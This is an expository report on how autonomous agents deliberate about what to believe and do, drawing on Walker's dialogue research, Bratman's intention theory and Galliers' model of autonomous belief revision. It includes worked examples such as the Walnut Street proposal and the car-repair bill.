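# Deliberation in autonomous agents: how they decide what to believe and do, and how communication helps

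## What deliberation is

Deliberation is the process of deciding what to believe and what to do. This definition comes from Walker's *Discourse and Deliberation* (1994), a computational linguistics paper about how two agents reach a shared plan through conversation. In this literature, an agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, whether a person or a program. Walker's opening example is "Let's walk along Walnut St. It's shorter."

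Whoever hears this has to decide whether Walnut Street really is shorter and whether to walk along it. Deciding one does not settle the other. The hearer may agree that the route is shorter but refuse to take it because the other street has more shade, or may doubt the claim but take the route anyway, having no strong preference. A definition of deliberation therefore needs to cover both belief and action.

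### The basic vocabulary

A belief is something the agent takes to be true, such as that the Walnut Street route is shorter. A desire is something the agent wants or cares about, here presumably to arrive without walking further than necessary. An option is a possible action the agent has not yet committed to, such as taking Walnut Street or whatever street the pair would otherwise take. An intention is an action or plan the agent has committed to. A proposal is a message suggesting that the hearer, or both agents, adopt an option, such as "Let's walk along Walnut St." A warrant is a reason for accepting a proposal, such as "It's shorter."

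The terms "option" and "intention" need more care when two agents plan together. Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, counts an act as an option until both agents have committed to it, when it becomes an intention. The speaker may have decided on Walnut Street before she speaks, but it remains an option for the pair until the hearer agrees.

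A warrant also depends on what the hearer wants. A route's shortness counts in its favor only if the hearer wants a short walk, and counts against it if they are out for exercise. So a warrant is a belief that becomes a reason for acting when combined with a suitable desire. Walker uses "support" for a reason to accept an assertion. In her example, a speaker claims that President Clinton has to take a stand on abortion rights for poor women, then adds that he's the President to make the claim more believable.

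Intention is the least obvious item in the list, since beliefs and desires might seem enough to explain what an agent does. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues for treating it separately, and Payne's lecture slides, *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions* (2017), quote an example from Bratman's later writing. His desire to play basketball this afternoon is only one influence on what he will do, and it has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons and plays when the afternoon comes.

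Some philosophers object that an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues that this matters little to someone building an agent. Intentions play a different role in the design from mere desires, which is reason enough to treat them separately, whatever they consist of. The argument is convincing as a point about design, but it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute.

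### Reasoning about how things are and about what to do

Philosophers have long called the two halves of Walker's definition theoretical reasoning, which concerns how things are, and practical reasoning, which concerns what to do. John Pollock's *Planning Agents* makes much the same division between epistemic and practical cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* offers more than one way to distinguish the two, and the choice affects whether "deciding what to believe" makes sense.

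One way to distinguish theoretical from practical reasoning is by their purpose. People use theoretical reasoning to explain what happened or predict what will happen next, from a standpoint that anyone could share, and practical reasoning to work out what someone in a particular predicament ought to do. On this view, only actions seem to be matters for decision, and beliefs simply reflect the facts.

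The encyclopedia entry describes another reading as arguably better, and this reading fits Walker's definition much more closely. On it, both kinds of reasoning involve weighing reasons and working out what one ought to do with them. Reasons for belief are, at least typically, evidence that makes a proposition more likely to be true, while reasons for action make an action worth performing. A street map can be evidence that Walnut Street is shorter, and the shorter distance can make the street worth taking. The hearer weighs considerations in both cases, but by different standards.

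Theoretical reasoning changes an agent's beliefs, and practical reasoning changes its intentions. Practical reasoning doesn't itself produce bodily movement, because the hearer can finish deciding about Walnut Street before either person has taken a step. An agent adjusts its beliefs to fit the world, but tries to change the world to fit its intentions. If the hearer measures the route and finds it longer, the hearer should drop the belief that it is shorter. But noticing that the two of them are not yet on Walnut Street is no reason to drop the intention to walk there.

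Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning stops. On the narrowest view, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and forming the intention is a further step outside reasoning. On a broader view, it ends in the intention, and on the broadest, which many trace to Aristotle, it ends in the action. The dispute persists because people sometimes judge that they ought to do something without forming the intention to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who goes on reading a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper.

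Walker takes the middle position in her model of dialogue. An agent works out whether a proposal is the best option it knows of, and if the agent accepts the proposal, the option becomes an intention. Her agents therefore cannot suffer from weakness of will, because they adopt the option they judge best. This simplifies how people decide, but it is probably a sensible way to build a program.

In Walker's model, the two halves of the definition are separate processes. Agents use belief deliberation to decide what to believe when the evidence conflicts, and intention deliberation to decide which of several options to pursue. Theorists disagree about whether the two processes are really one.

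### Choosing an option and finding a way

Practical reasoning can be further divided into deliberation in a narrow sense (deciding which end or option to pursue) and means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a given goal). Michael Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describes the first as deciding what state of affairs to bring about and the second as deciding how to bring it about. Deliberation produces intentions, and in Payne's version of this scheme, means-end reasoning produces plans.

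An agent can commit to a goal before deciding how to achieve it. In an example from *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), an agent decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. Settling every detail first would waste effort, because much of what the agent planned for would have changed by the time it got there.

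But the line between ends and means is less clear than the textbook wording suggests, as the Walnut Street example shows. The two walkers have already settled their end, which in Walker's later telling is to get to work, and the street is only a means. Taken literally, the distinction between what and how would make their choice of street means-end reasoning, with no deliberation involved.

Bratman and colleagues avoid this by separating means-end reasoning from deliberation. The means-end reasoner only proposes options. For an agent that intends to read a certain book, these might be going to the library and going to the bookstore. Deliberation then weighs the competing options that fit the agent's existing plans and produces an intention. That intention may need means of its own, which starts the cycle again. If the agent chooses the bookstore, for example, going there changes from a means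 into an end, and the agent has to find a route.

Walker adopts this arrangement. Her agents generate options by means-end reasoning, propose them to each other, and deliberate about the proposals they receive. Choosing between Walnut Street and another street therefore counts as deliberation. This seems the better way to divide the subject, because the difficulty of a decision usually comes from having competing options, which occur among means as often as among ends.

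Authors use the word "deliberation" in quite different ways. Aristotle's meaning is nearly the reverse of the one in Wooldridge's textbook. According to *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, good deliberation for Aristotle begins with a wish for some end. The reasoner asks how to attain it, then how to attain the means, and so on until reaching an action they can perform. Wooldridge would call all of that means-end reasoning. Walton (2019), in *Practical Reasoning in the Deliberations of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent*, uses "practical reasoning" for the means-end part and works with formal systems of "deliberation dialogue", in which people deliberate together in conversation. Bratman and his co-authors use "deliberation" only for weighing options for action. Many authors, then, would not say that a person deliberates about whether a street is shorter. This report uses the word in Walker's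 wide sense, which covers belief as well as action.

### Decisions that need no deliberation

Even in the wide sense, not every choice counts as deliberation. In the MIT doctoral thesis *A Model for Deliberation, Action and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) distinguishes deliberating from mere choosing. A party guest who takes a drink from an offered tray without thinking is merely choosing. The guest deliberates if the tray prompts the questions "Should I have another? Who is driving home?" A customer at an ice cream parlor who always orders the available flavor that ranks highest on a private list is also merely choosing, even though this involves some comparison.

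Doyle distinguishes choosing from deliberating by what the result depends on. A chooser follows a routine, so the result depends on that routine and the state of the world. A deliberator's result also depends on which of its own principles it calls to mind while thinking about the question. Doyle admits that the boundary is hazy. His shopping examples show why an agent would want both, since nobody gains by researching a can of tuna as thoroughly as a car. He buys the same brand and size of tuna as last time unless the price has changed or something comparable is on sale. For a car, he talks to friends, reads magazines, decides between new and used, and test-drives several models.

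A routine of this kind often results from earlier deliberation. Someone who has decided to go by unit price alone can turn the decision into a fixed procedure and stop reconsidering it at every shelf. An agent may also adopt a companion's suggestion without weighing it. The literature calls an agent that always does this "helpful" and one that decides for itself "autonomous".

### Where the idea came from

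Walker's definition has several sources, which began with different problems. Bratman asked how the philosophy of mind would change if it took plans for the future seriously. In papers from the early 1980s and in his 1987 book, he argued that intentions are elements of partial plans, and that these plans are inputs to further reasoning. In 1988, he and two artificial intelligence researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, outlined an artificial agent based on the theory.

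According to Bratman and colleagues, researchers on automated planning had concentrated on means-end reasoning, searching for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. Decision theorists had concentrated on weighing alternatives, and took the list of alternatives as given. A working agent needs to do both in limited time, because the world may change while it is still thinking. Cariani says their paper has two thousand citations and regards it as a notable case of a philosophical theory influencing a field of AI.

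Bratman's theory is mainly about action. Walker could turn to Doyle for the idea that an agent also decides what to believe. Doyle's thesis treated reasoning as a kind of action, so that a program could decide which inferences to make just as it decided what else to do. The actions it chose between could be mental ones, such as believing something. In a survey, *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) connected this idea with economics. We can use logic to check whether an inference is sound, but not to decide which sound inferences are worth making. A reasoner whose only rule was "If it's sound, do it!" would produce worthless conclusions endlessly. Doyle therefore applied the theory of rational choice to thinking as well as acting. In this theory, an agent picks the alternative it most prefers, often by comparing expected utilities (the values of the possible outcomes, each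 weighted by its probability).

Julia Galliers studied how agents revise their beliefs when they communicate with each other. In *Belief revision and a theory of communication* (1990), she extended an existing AI tool for tracking the reasons behind beliefs so that an agent no longer had to accept new evidence as true. The agent chooses whether to revise its beliefs as well as how. *Autonomous belief revision and communication*, her chapter in a 1991 collection, justifies this choice on the grounds that no agent in an open system with many agents can have complete information about all the others at all times, so a message may be mistaken or incomplete. An agent that believed everything it heard would adopt other agents' errors along with their knowledge.

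Walker joined these strands in the study of conversation. Much of her evidence came from 55 dialogues in five hours of a live radio call-in show about personal finance, and they illustrate both halves of her definition. In *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, Walker (1992) quotes two of the callers, Joe and Ruth. The host tells Joe there is no reason why he shouldn't have a retirement account for last year, and Joe objects that he thought the accounts had only started this year. The host tells Ruth he would like to see fifteen thousand dollars of her money in a certificate running two and a half years. She checks that she has understood the figure, then answers "Gee. Not at my age." Joe is resisting a claim about the facts, and Ruth is resisting a plan for her savings. Both understand the host, but that doesn't oblige them to agree with him.

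To model such exchanges, Walker extended the agent design of Bratman, Israel and Pollack, which nobody had previously used for agents in dialogue. She took the idea that beliefs rest on evidence of different strengths from Galliers. Her 1994 definition of deliberation cites both Galliers and Doyle.

The move to conversation also changed the problem, because a speaker whose hearer will weigh what is said has to think about what the hearer needs in order to decide, which isn't always obvious. When Walker returned to the Walnut Street example in her later paper, she supposed that the hearer already knew the route was shorter, and the speaker said so anyway. Her framing raises the questions of how an agent decides what to believe and do, and what another agent can say to help it decide.

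## Helpful agents and autonomous agents

How much a speaker has to say depends on what the hearer does with a message. A helpful agent accepts assertions and proposals without weighing them, while an autonomous agent decides for itself whether to accept each one. Suppose one walker tells another, who didn't already know it, that the Walnut Street route is shorter. A helpful hearer now believes that the route is shorter, but an autonomous hearer has learned only that her companion claims it is, and she still has to decide whether to believe it.

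### A hearer who always accepts

Early work on programs that converse assumed a helpful hearer. In 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault treated speaking as an action that a program could plan, much as it might plan to stack blocks. Planning programs describe each action by an operator, which lists what must be true beforehand (the preconditions) and what becomes true afterwards (the effects). Walker reproduces their operator for informing a hearer of a proposition p:

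- Precondition: the speaker knows p.
- Want-precondition: the speaker wants to inform the hearer of p.
- Effect: the hearer knows p.

The operator contains no condition about the hearer. If the speaker knows that Walnut Street is shorter and wants to say so, the hearer ends up knowing it too, whatever she believed before. Perrault and Allen's companion paper, *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, gives an operator for putting one block on another, and even that requires both blocks to be clear first.

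They also define knowing p as believing p when p is true. The speaker therefore has to be right for an act of informing to succeed, so a successful one never gives the hearer a false belief. This makes helpfulness look safer than it is. The usual reason for weighing what other people say is that they may be wrong, and the operator doesn't cover that case.

Perrault and Allen write that a speaker cannot convince people of something against their will, and can only present enough evidence for them to decide to believe it. To represent this decision, they added a separate act, called DECIDE TO BELIEVE, between hearing and knowing. Its only precondition is that the hearer believes the speaker wants her to know p, and its effect is that she knows p. They call the act "admittedly simplistic". Requests work in the same way, since the hearer comes to want to do something once she recognizes that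 the speaker wants her to do it. In both cases, the hearer cannot decide otherwise. That was reasonable for their program, which played an information clerk at a railway station, because a clerk has little reason to argue with a passenger who wants to know when the train leaves.

Another approach is to give the speaker a weaker goal. In *Communication Breakdown?*, Kibble traces this approach to a 1979 paper by Cohen and Perrault, where informing a hearer of p only makes her believe that the speaker believes p. Getting her to believe p takes a second act, CONVINCE, which works if the hearer trusts the speaker completely. Kibble objects that even the weaker effect changes the hearer's mental state without her consent, since she might think the speaker is lying. He quotes Wooldridge's statement of the underlying paradox that if I have complete control over my mental state, "nothing you say will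 have any effect" on it.

The paradox seems to depend on an unreasonably strong idea of control. An agent has to register what someone said before it can weigh it, so some change in its mental state has to come first. It can automatically accept that the speaker said something and still reserve judgment about whether the speaker was sincere or correct. A later standard for messages between programs, from the standards body FIPA, takes roughly this approach, making the receiver's belief in a message depend on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. Kibble rightly adds that the receiver should also consult its own evidence, because a sincere and normally reliable sender can still be mistaken.

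### Acceptance as a default

Perrault later weakened the inform operator by making acceptance a default, which is a conclusion to draw unless something counts against it. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, writes his belief transfer rule like this:

Say(A, B, p) → Bel(B, p)

If A says p to B, then by default B comes to believe p. A second rule, belief persistence, covers what B believed already:

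Bel(B, p, t₀) → Bel(B, p, t₁)

If B believed p at one time, by default B still believes it later. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed a similar rule, the conversational default rule CDR2, by which a hearer adopts a proposed action by default. Under either rule, the hearer accepts only if they are cooperative and don't already believe or intend the opposite.

The two belief rules can conflict. In one of the radio dialogues, the host tells a caller that a firm has been remiss in not sending him a tax form. The caller replies that he thought the firm would wait until the end of the thirty months. Belief transfer implies that he now accepts the host's claim, but belief persistence implies that he still thinks the firm was entitled to wait. The host has to treat the remark as resistance, although the caller has only reported what he used to think.

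Walker's main complaint is that default acceptance doesn't explain a common kind of reply. The host tells another caller that she and her husband can move their retirement money around "without penalty", and she answers "Without penalty", with the falling tone of a statement. She had no earlier belief to the contrary, so by default she has already accepted the claim, and repeating the words should be pointless. Yet in the 55 dialogues, Walker counted 93 replies that repeated, rephrased or drew an inference from what the other speaker had just said, and most of them signaled acceptance. In her view, callers do this because a hearer has to supply acceptance, and the speaker wants evidence of it.

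This is suggestive, but it doesn't show why the callers chose those words. Walker points out that a repetition can also prompt the other person to say more. The broadcast was very clear and no caller misheard the host, so the callers had no obvious need to prove they had heard him word for word.

### Accepting or rejecting every message

Walker calls the older view, in which hearing a claim is the same as believing it, the no-autonomy assumption. She assumes instead that a hearer accepts or rejects, openly or by implication, every utterance meant to change the hearer's beliefs or intentions. The speaker therefore needs to know the hearer's response before building on a claim or proposal. Otherwise, the two may leave the conversation with different plans.

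Agents that share a larger goal still need to agree on the steps. In some earlier models, an agent that had joined a shared plan had to accept every step the other agent proposed. Walker's agents can agree to furnish a house together and still disagree about the couch. When an agent receives a proposal, it checks the proposal against its beliefs, works out which intention it would serve, compares it with the other options it knows of, and accepts or rejects it. In her program, however, an agent stores every assertion it hears and resolves contradictions only when it later retrieves the related beliefs from memory.

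Objecting to advice can help even when the objection is mistaken. Joe, the caller who thought retirement accounts had only started this year, objected to the host's advice about last year. The host corrected him, explaining that the accounts had been available to anyone who wasn't already in a pension plan. Joe then mentioned that his company had a pension, and the host concluded that he was not eligible. A helpful hearer would have accepted the advice at the start and never heard the condition that ruled it out.

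Conversation would be tedious if agents had to say whether they accepted every sentence. Walker's collaborative principle avoids this by requiring participants to provide evidence of a detected discrepancy in belief as soon as possible. The first opportunity comes immediately after the assertion or proposal. If the hearer continues the conversation without objecting then, the speaker may infer that she has accepted it. "Silence" here means not objecting, even if the hearer keeps talking.

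Walker's simulated agents, Bill and Kim, reach most of their agreements this way. Bill proposes putting a green rug in the study. Kim accepts the rug by proposing a green lamp for the same room, and Bill accepts the lamp by proposing a green couch. Kim then says no to the couch and proposes a purple one. The rug and the lamp are now part of the plan, though neither agent said yes to them.

How strong is an inference from silence? To represent this, Walker attaches an endorsement to each of the speaker's assumptions, a label that records the kind and strength of its source. She uses three levels:

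hypothesis < default < linguistic

When a speaker finishes a sentence, she assumes that the hearer was paying attention, heard her correctly, understood what she meant, drew the intended inferences, and accepts what she said. These assumptions start as hypotheses and become defaults once the hearer has taken a turn without any sign of trouble. Some replies provide linguistic evidence for particular assumptions. A repetition shows that the hearer was paying attention and heard the words, and a paraphrase shows that the hearer understood them too. Acceptance remains a default in both cases, because people can repeat or rephrase a claim they don't believe. A conclusion drawn from several assumptions is only as strong as the weakest of them.

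Walker's rule differs from Perrault's mainly in timing. Under Perrault's belief transfer, the speaker has a default conclusion as soon as she stops talking, and it can clash with another default of equal strength. Under Walker's rule, she has only a hypothesis until the hearer has had a turn. When the caller with the missing tax form reports what he thought before, belief persistence produces a default that outranks the host's hypothesis that the caller believed him, so the rejection succeeds without a tie.

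The speaker also has to recognize rejections, including ones that don't contradict her. If A says "There's a man in the garage" and B answers "There's something in the garage", B's reply follows logically from A's statement but still rejects it, because B has pointedly confirmed less than A claimed. Walker found only 31 rejections in the radio dialogues, 19 of assertions and 12 of proposals, and she classified them herself, so her list of types is probably incomplete.

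The collaborative principle has two limits. It covers only discrepancies that the hearer has detected, so a hearer who misses a conflict will stay quiet without agreeing in any useful sense. It also assumes that the hearer is willing to reveal her disagreement, which is reasonable when people call a radio show for advice but not in general, since a negotiator may hold back an objection for later. Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, assumes neither benevolence nor sincerity. Her agents control what they reveal as well as what they accept, and she tests the theory on a real trade union negotiation and a scene from *Othello*.

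Galliers also argues that cooperation needs conflict. In most earlier systems, cooperative agents always adopted each other's goals, so conflicts never arose or the agents avoided them. She thinks this makes a group rigid, because agents need to be able to disagree and then change each other's minds when circumstances change unexpectedly.

### When a reason can change the answer

If hearers differ in this way, a speaker shouldn't always give reasons. Walker considers whether an agent A who wants an agent B to accept a proposal should include a warrant. If B is helpful, B accepts without one. If B deliberates but knows of no competing option, the proposal is B's best option with or without the warrant. In both cases the warrant only makes the conversation longer. A warrant can change the outcome only if B is autonomous and knows of competing options, because B then has to compare the options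 and can't do so without knowing something in the proposal's favor.

Suppose the second walker usually takes Chestnut Street and doesn't know how long the Walnut Street route is. "Let's walk along Walnut St." gives her no reason to change her usual route, but adding "It's shorter" does. Such a warrant may not change a listener's decision, though, because she may already have considered the distance or may care more about something else.

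Bill's reply to Kim shows a warrant at its most powerful. After she proposes the purple couch, he reminds her that the green one is worth 56 points and proposes it again. Furniture in this task is worth between 10 and 56 points, so the purple couch can't be worth more than the green one. Kim has known the values from the beginning, so the reminder helps only if she had failed to recall the green couch's value.

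Walker's treatment of the hearer with no competing option is less convincing because it assumes that any option is better than doing nothing. This holds in the furniture task, where every correctly placed piece adds at least 10 points, but it often fails elsewhere. The caller who refused to put fifteen thousand dollars into a long certificate gave age as the reason and named no other use for the money, so doing nothing was evidently good enough. If doing nothing counts as an option, most hearers have a competing option most of the time, and a warrant can matter more often than Walker's scheme implies.

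A hearer with no alternative may also refuse a proposal because she thinks it is impossible. Walker's agents reject a proposal when they believe its preconditions don't hold, even if they have nothing better to suggest. Evidence that the proposal is possible might help, but praising it wouldn't. Reasons to want an account weren't useful to Joe until he knew whether he could have had one last year.

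### Other meanings of autonomy

Walker's distinction concerns what an agent does with messages, but other researchers define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, count an agent as autonomous if it generates its own goals from its motivations, which are standing concerns such as hunger, curiosity or greed. Greed doesn't specify anything to achieve, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. In their model, each motivation has a strength that may be fixed or vary. Hunger, for example, grows when the agent goes without food.

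Luck and colleagues use "agent" for anything that serves a goal. A knife is my agent when I cut a steak with it. The knife can't refuse to be used, whereas an autonomous agent takes on someone else's goal only if doing so serves its own motivations. If Michael asks Steve to help write a paper, Steve can refuse. Luck and colleagues connect their view with Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea of goal autonomy. A courier who may choose the route but never the destination would lack autonomy in this sense, because the courier chooses only the means.

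On this definition, an agent either generates its own goals or it doesn't, but others treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Luck and colleagues describe a scheme by Barber and Martin in which an agent has complete autonomy if it decides alone, less as more participants share the decision, and none if it only follows commands. Van der Vecht and colleagues, in *Influence-based autonomy levels in agent Decision-making* (2007), similarly relate an agent's autonomy to how much other agents intervene in its decision process. They want designers to be able to adjust that autonomy to coordinate groups.

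An agent can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. Bill and Kim turn down each other's proposals, which makes them autonomous in Walker's sense. But their programmer gave them their task and their only desire, to maximize utility, so it's doubtful that they generate their own goals. Doyle notes that an artificial agent's preferences may result from design and may still differ from the designer's, by mistake or on purpose. Conversely, a robot with its own hunger and curiosity might believe everything passers-by told it.

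Walker's sense is the most useful for deliberation, because it requires only that an agent test messages against its beliefs and desires, wherever those came from, and doesn't specify how the agent should test them. Dastani, Dignum and Meyer (2004), in *Autonomy and agent deliberation*, treat the ability to make decisions as an important aspect of autonomy. They assume that there is no single correct process for making decisions, so the process could be to let someone else decide.

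### When an autonomous agent defers

Doyle imagines traveling with a companion who is like-minded but more knowledgeable. He writes that it may be perfectly rational to imitate the companion without much thought, assuming the companion is acting rationally. The theory of rational choice doesn't require an agent to have worked out that its choice is best. He calls a choice explicitly rational if the agent calculated and compared the alternatives, and implicitly rational if it just turned out to be the best one. He expects implicitly rational methods to need less computation, and recommends them for artificial agents where possible.

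The companion has to know the roads and share the traveler's tastes. Knowledge makes the companion's beliefs about the roads better than the traveler's own, and similar tastes mean that a road the companion likes will suit the traveler too. A traveler with a bad knee can learn about the roads from an expert guide who loves steep climbs, but copying the guide's choices would work poorly. That traveler should probably accept the guide's assertions but still weigh the guide's proposals.

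Someone watching the two on the road couldn't tell the imitating traveler from a helpful agent. Walker describes an autonomous hearer as one who deliberates about every proposal, so by that definition the traveler is not autonomous during the trip. That standard seems too strict. Luck and colleagues allow an autonomous agent to hand decisions to others when this serves its interests, as people do when they defer to an expert. The traveler has already assessed the companion and so doesn't need to assess each suggestion.

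If the companion misreads two timetables in a row, or turns out to want a very different kind of holiday, the autonomous traveler has a reason to stop copying them. A helpful agent has no such reason, because its acceptance never depended on what it believed about the speaker. So an agent can defer to another and remain autonomous if its deference rests on beliefs about the other agent that it can revise.

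Good results alone don't make an agent autonomous. As Doyle says, even a stopped clock is right twice a day, and a fixed rule can produce a rational choice in the same way. A program built to always copy one reliable companion would choose well as long as the companion remained reliable, but its designer would have done the deliberating.

A harder case is a traveler who had good reasons for deferring and then stopped paying attention. She would change her policy if she noticed the companion's mistakes, but she no longer looks for them, and looking would take some of the effort that copying was meant to save. Luck and colleagues raise a similar problem for agents with adjustable autonomy. They regard it as an open question how often to check the agent's performance and whether the agent itself should judge when to seek help. Here it makes more sense to treat autonomy as a matter of degree,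 so that the traveler comes closer to being a helpful agent the less often she checks for mistakes.

Deference also makes silence less informative. If the companion proposes a road and the traveler doesn't object, the companion can correctly infer from the collaborative principle that she accepts it. But she hasn't compared it with any other road, so her agreement is no evidence that the companion chose well. A companion who relies on her to catch mistakes, as Joe's objection led the host to notice his own mistake, would be wrong to be reassured by her silence.

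## How an agent decides whether to believe what it is told

An autonomous agent that isn't deferring to anyone needs a way to test a claim against what it already believes. Galliers worked out such a test in her theory of autonomous belief revision and built it into a program, the Increased Coherence Model. *Automating the librarian*, by Cawsey, Galliers and colleagues, describes how the program works and presents an experimental system that uses it to help library users decide what to search for. Library conversations suit the theory because both the user and the librarian change their minds. In one example, a user asks for a book on cacti and the librarian assumes that he wants to grow them. He actually wants a book on the diseases cacti cause, and then half agrees to consider other house plants as well.

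In the theory, an agent fully accepts whatever it believes instead of assigning it a probability, but it would give up some beliefs more readily than others. Galliers ties the strength of a belief to how well it persists when challenged. For example, two people can be equally certain that a shop is open, but one may drop the belief as soon as someone contradicts it, while the other keeps it until they see the locked door.

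An agent's beliefs rest on ground assumptions, such as what it saw or what someone told it. Each ground assumption has an endorsement that records its source. Derived beliefs follow from the assumptions and have no endorsement of their own, because there is no obvious way to calculate one from several sources. A belief of either sort is a core belief if it matters in the current situation. For someone collecting a car from a garage, a belief about whether she has to pay is a core belief.

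### From an observation to a decision

An observation is anything that reaches the agent from outside, including a remark. Suppose the garage tells the agent that there is nothing to pay. The agent stores this claim and immediately creates its negation, that there is something to pay. It gives the claim an endorsement that reflects the claim's source and how firmly the speaker made it. The negation has no source, so it counts only as a hypothesis.

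The program then draws some inferences from each and builds candidate sets of beliefs. Every set must be consistent and contain either the claim or its negation. Finally, the program compares the sets. The agent accepts what the garage said if the preferred set contains the claim, and rejects it otherwise.

The agent's existing beliefs are always one of the candidate sets, so it accepts a new claim only if doing so is better than keeping them. The agent exercises its autonomy in this choice. But every set must contain either the claim or its negation, so an agent that keeps its old beliefs also adopts the negation. For example, someone who had no opinion about the bill and distrusted the garage's claim that there was none would come to believe that there was a bill, if only as a hypothesis.

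The program represents doubt by letting several sets tie for most preferred. If one of these sets contains the claim and another contains its negation, the agent doesn't yet believe either. This gives it a reason to ask a question, and Cawsey and colleagues treat much of dialogue as an attempt to gather information that would break such ties.

### Three filters in a strict order

The program compares the candidate sets by connectivity, endorsement and conservation, in that order. It applies the next criterion only if more than one set remains.

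Connectivity is the number of core beliefs for which a revision supplies an additional justification. The program ignores the number of links to each belief, so five new arguments for one core belief count the same as one argument. The rationale for this measure is that a belief is more useful if it helps to explain others.

Endorsement concerns the sources of the assumptions in each set. Cawsey and colleagues rank them as follows, with equal sources on the same row:

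| Rank | Endorsement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First-hand, strong | Seeing something clearly |
| 2 | Second-hand, strong; specific assumption | A definite statement; a belief about this particular garage |
| 3 | First-hand, weak | A poor glimpse |
| 4 | Second-hand, weak; default | A hesitant remark; a belief about what garages usually do |
| 5 | Strong value | A firm ethical or social value |
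| 6 | Weak value | A less firm one |
| 7 | Hypothesis | The negation of a claim |

"First-hand" means perceived and "second-hand" means conveyed in language, so even an expert's testimony is second-hand. The program prefers the set with more strong first-hand assumptions. If the sets tie, it compares strong statements and specific assumptions, and only then the weaker sources. Walker's shorter scale puts linguistic evidence above a default, but this program ranks a hesitant remark equal to a default.

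Conservation favors the set that has most in common with what the agent believed before.

Because the order is strict, no advantage on a later criterion can make up for a shortfall on an earlier one. This seems to be a weakness for connectivity. Suppose a rumor contradicts something the agent saw for herself. If the rumor would help to explain two of her core beliefs and what she saw supports only one, the program chooses the rumor without comparing the sources. Conspiracy theories can be attractive for much the same reason. Cawsey and colleagues defend the order as intuitive, and as practical because the program can discard poorer sets early without working out everything about them.

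### Adding a belief or rebuilding

The program first tries belief addition, the kind of revision that takes less computation. It adds the claim to each currently preferred set and, separately, adds the claim's negation to each. If all the results are consistent, the filters choose among them, and the program leaves the rest of its memory alone.

If any of the results is inconsistent, the program switches to belief modification and starts again from its whole database. The database contains all the ground assumptions it has stored, including ones it currently disbelieves, so the agent can accept a claim it once rejected when new evidence arrives. The program also treats the beliefs that appeared in every previously preferred set as extra assumptions. It gives them slightly higher endorsement than a hypothesis, so the agent slightly favors its old conclusions.

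Checking every combination of assumptions for consistency would be slow, so the program uses an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a bookkeeping method that de Kleer published in 1986. The system labels each derived belief with the minimal sets of assumptions from which it follows. It also keeps a list of "nogoods", minimal combinations of assumptions that lead to a contradiction. Any larger set that includes a nogood must also be inconsistent, so the program can rule it out without working through its consequences. When the agent gives up an assumption, the program can use the labels to find the conclusions that depended on it.

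The agent keeps some of those conclusions. If one has become an assumption in its own right, the agent holds it until something contradicts it, even after abandoning every reason for it. People often do this because they remember what they concluded long after they have forgotten why. Keeping a conclusion is harder to defend when someone remembers the reason for it and now knows that the reason was wrong.

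### The car repair

In Galliers's main example, an agent called J is going to collect her car from her usual garage after it has broken down again. She reasons about the bill in two ways. One is that the garage is respectable and will have fixed the fault, and repairs usually cost money, so she will have to pay. The other is that the garage failed to fix the fault last time and will feel guilty, so it may not charge her. At this stage, called State 0, the assumption that there is a bill is a default, and the assumption that there isn't is only a hypothesis. J expects to pay. Two belief sets tie for first place, and they differ only on whether the car had several faults or a single fault that was hard to find.

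The assistant then tells her that the car is ready and adds, "I don't think there's anything to pay." In State 1, J still expects to pay. Cawsey and colleagues explain that not paying now has somewhat better endorsement, but conservation outweighs it.

Taken literally, this would break the program's rules, because conservation can't outweigh endorsement. But a weak second-hand statement has the same rank as a default, so the two sides tie on endorsement, and conservation then favors what J already believed. Connectivity has to tie as well, which is plausible because each side supports one core belief about payment. The endorsement for not paying is better only in comparison with State 0, when it was a hypothesis. The paper's text calls it a default in that state, but the diagram marks it as a hypothesis, and the assistant's remark is an improvement only if the diagram is right.

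J's decision therefore depends on how a hesitant remark ranks against a default. If the remark ranked one step above the default, she would have to believe the assistant, however many of her other beliefs she had to change.

Still unsure, J asks the proprietor, who says, "No, there's nothing to pay." This is a strong second-hand statement, which outranks a default, so in State 2 J believes she has nothing to pay.

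| State | Endorsement for paying | Endorsement for not paying | What decides | J's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default | Hypothesis | Endorsement | She will pay |
| 1 | Default | Second-hand, weak | Conservation | She will pay |
| 2 | Default | Second-hand, strong | Endorsement | She won't pay |

Three sets now tie, and they differ on whether the garage feels guilty or nothing was wrong with the car in the first place. J might well ask about that next.

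The strength of a statement depends on the hearer as well as the speaker. In the library system, a user wants documents on Greek-Turkish relations after 1974, and the part of the program that chooses databases suggests a history database. The user flatly refuses. The part that talks to the user passes on the refusal as a strong statement, but the database chooser treats it as weak because it doesn't consider the sender knowledgeable about databases. The chooser keeps its original belief and explains that the history database can select documents by date, and the user weakly agrees.

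The downgrade probably decided the outcome, because the suggestion relied on a default rule, which a strong refusal would have outranked. It's reasonable to discount people who don't know the subject, but an agent could protect any belief by thinking poorly of everyone who disagrees. The filters can't prevent this, because they start from the endorsements the hearer has already assigned.

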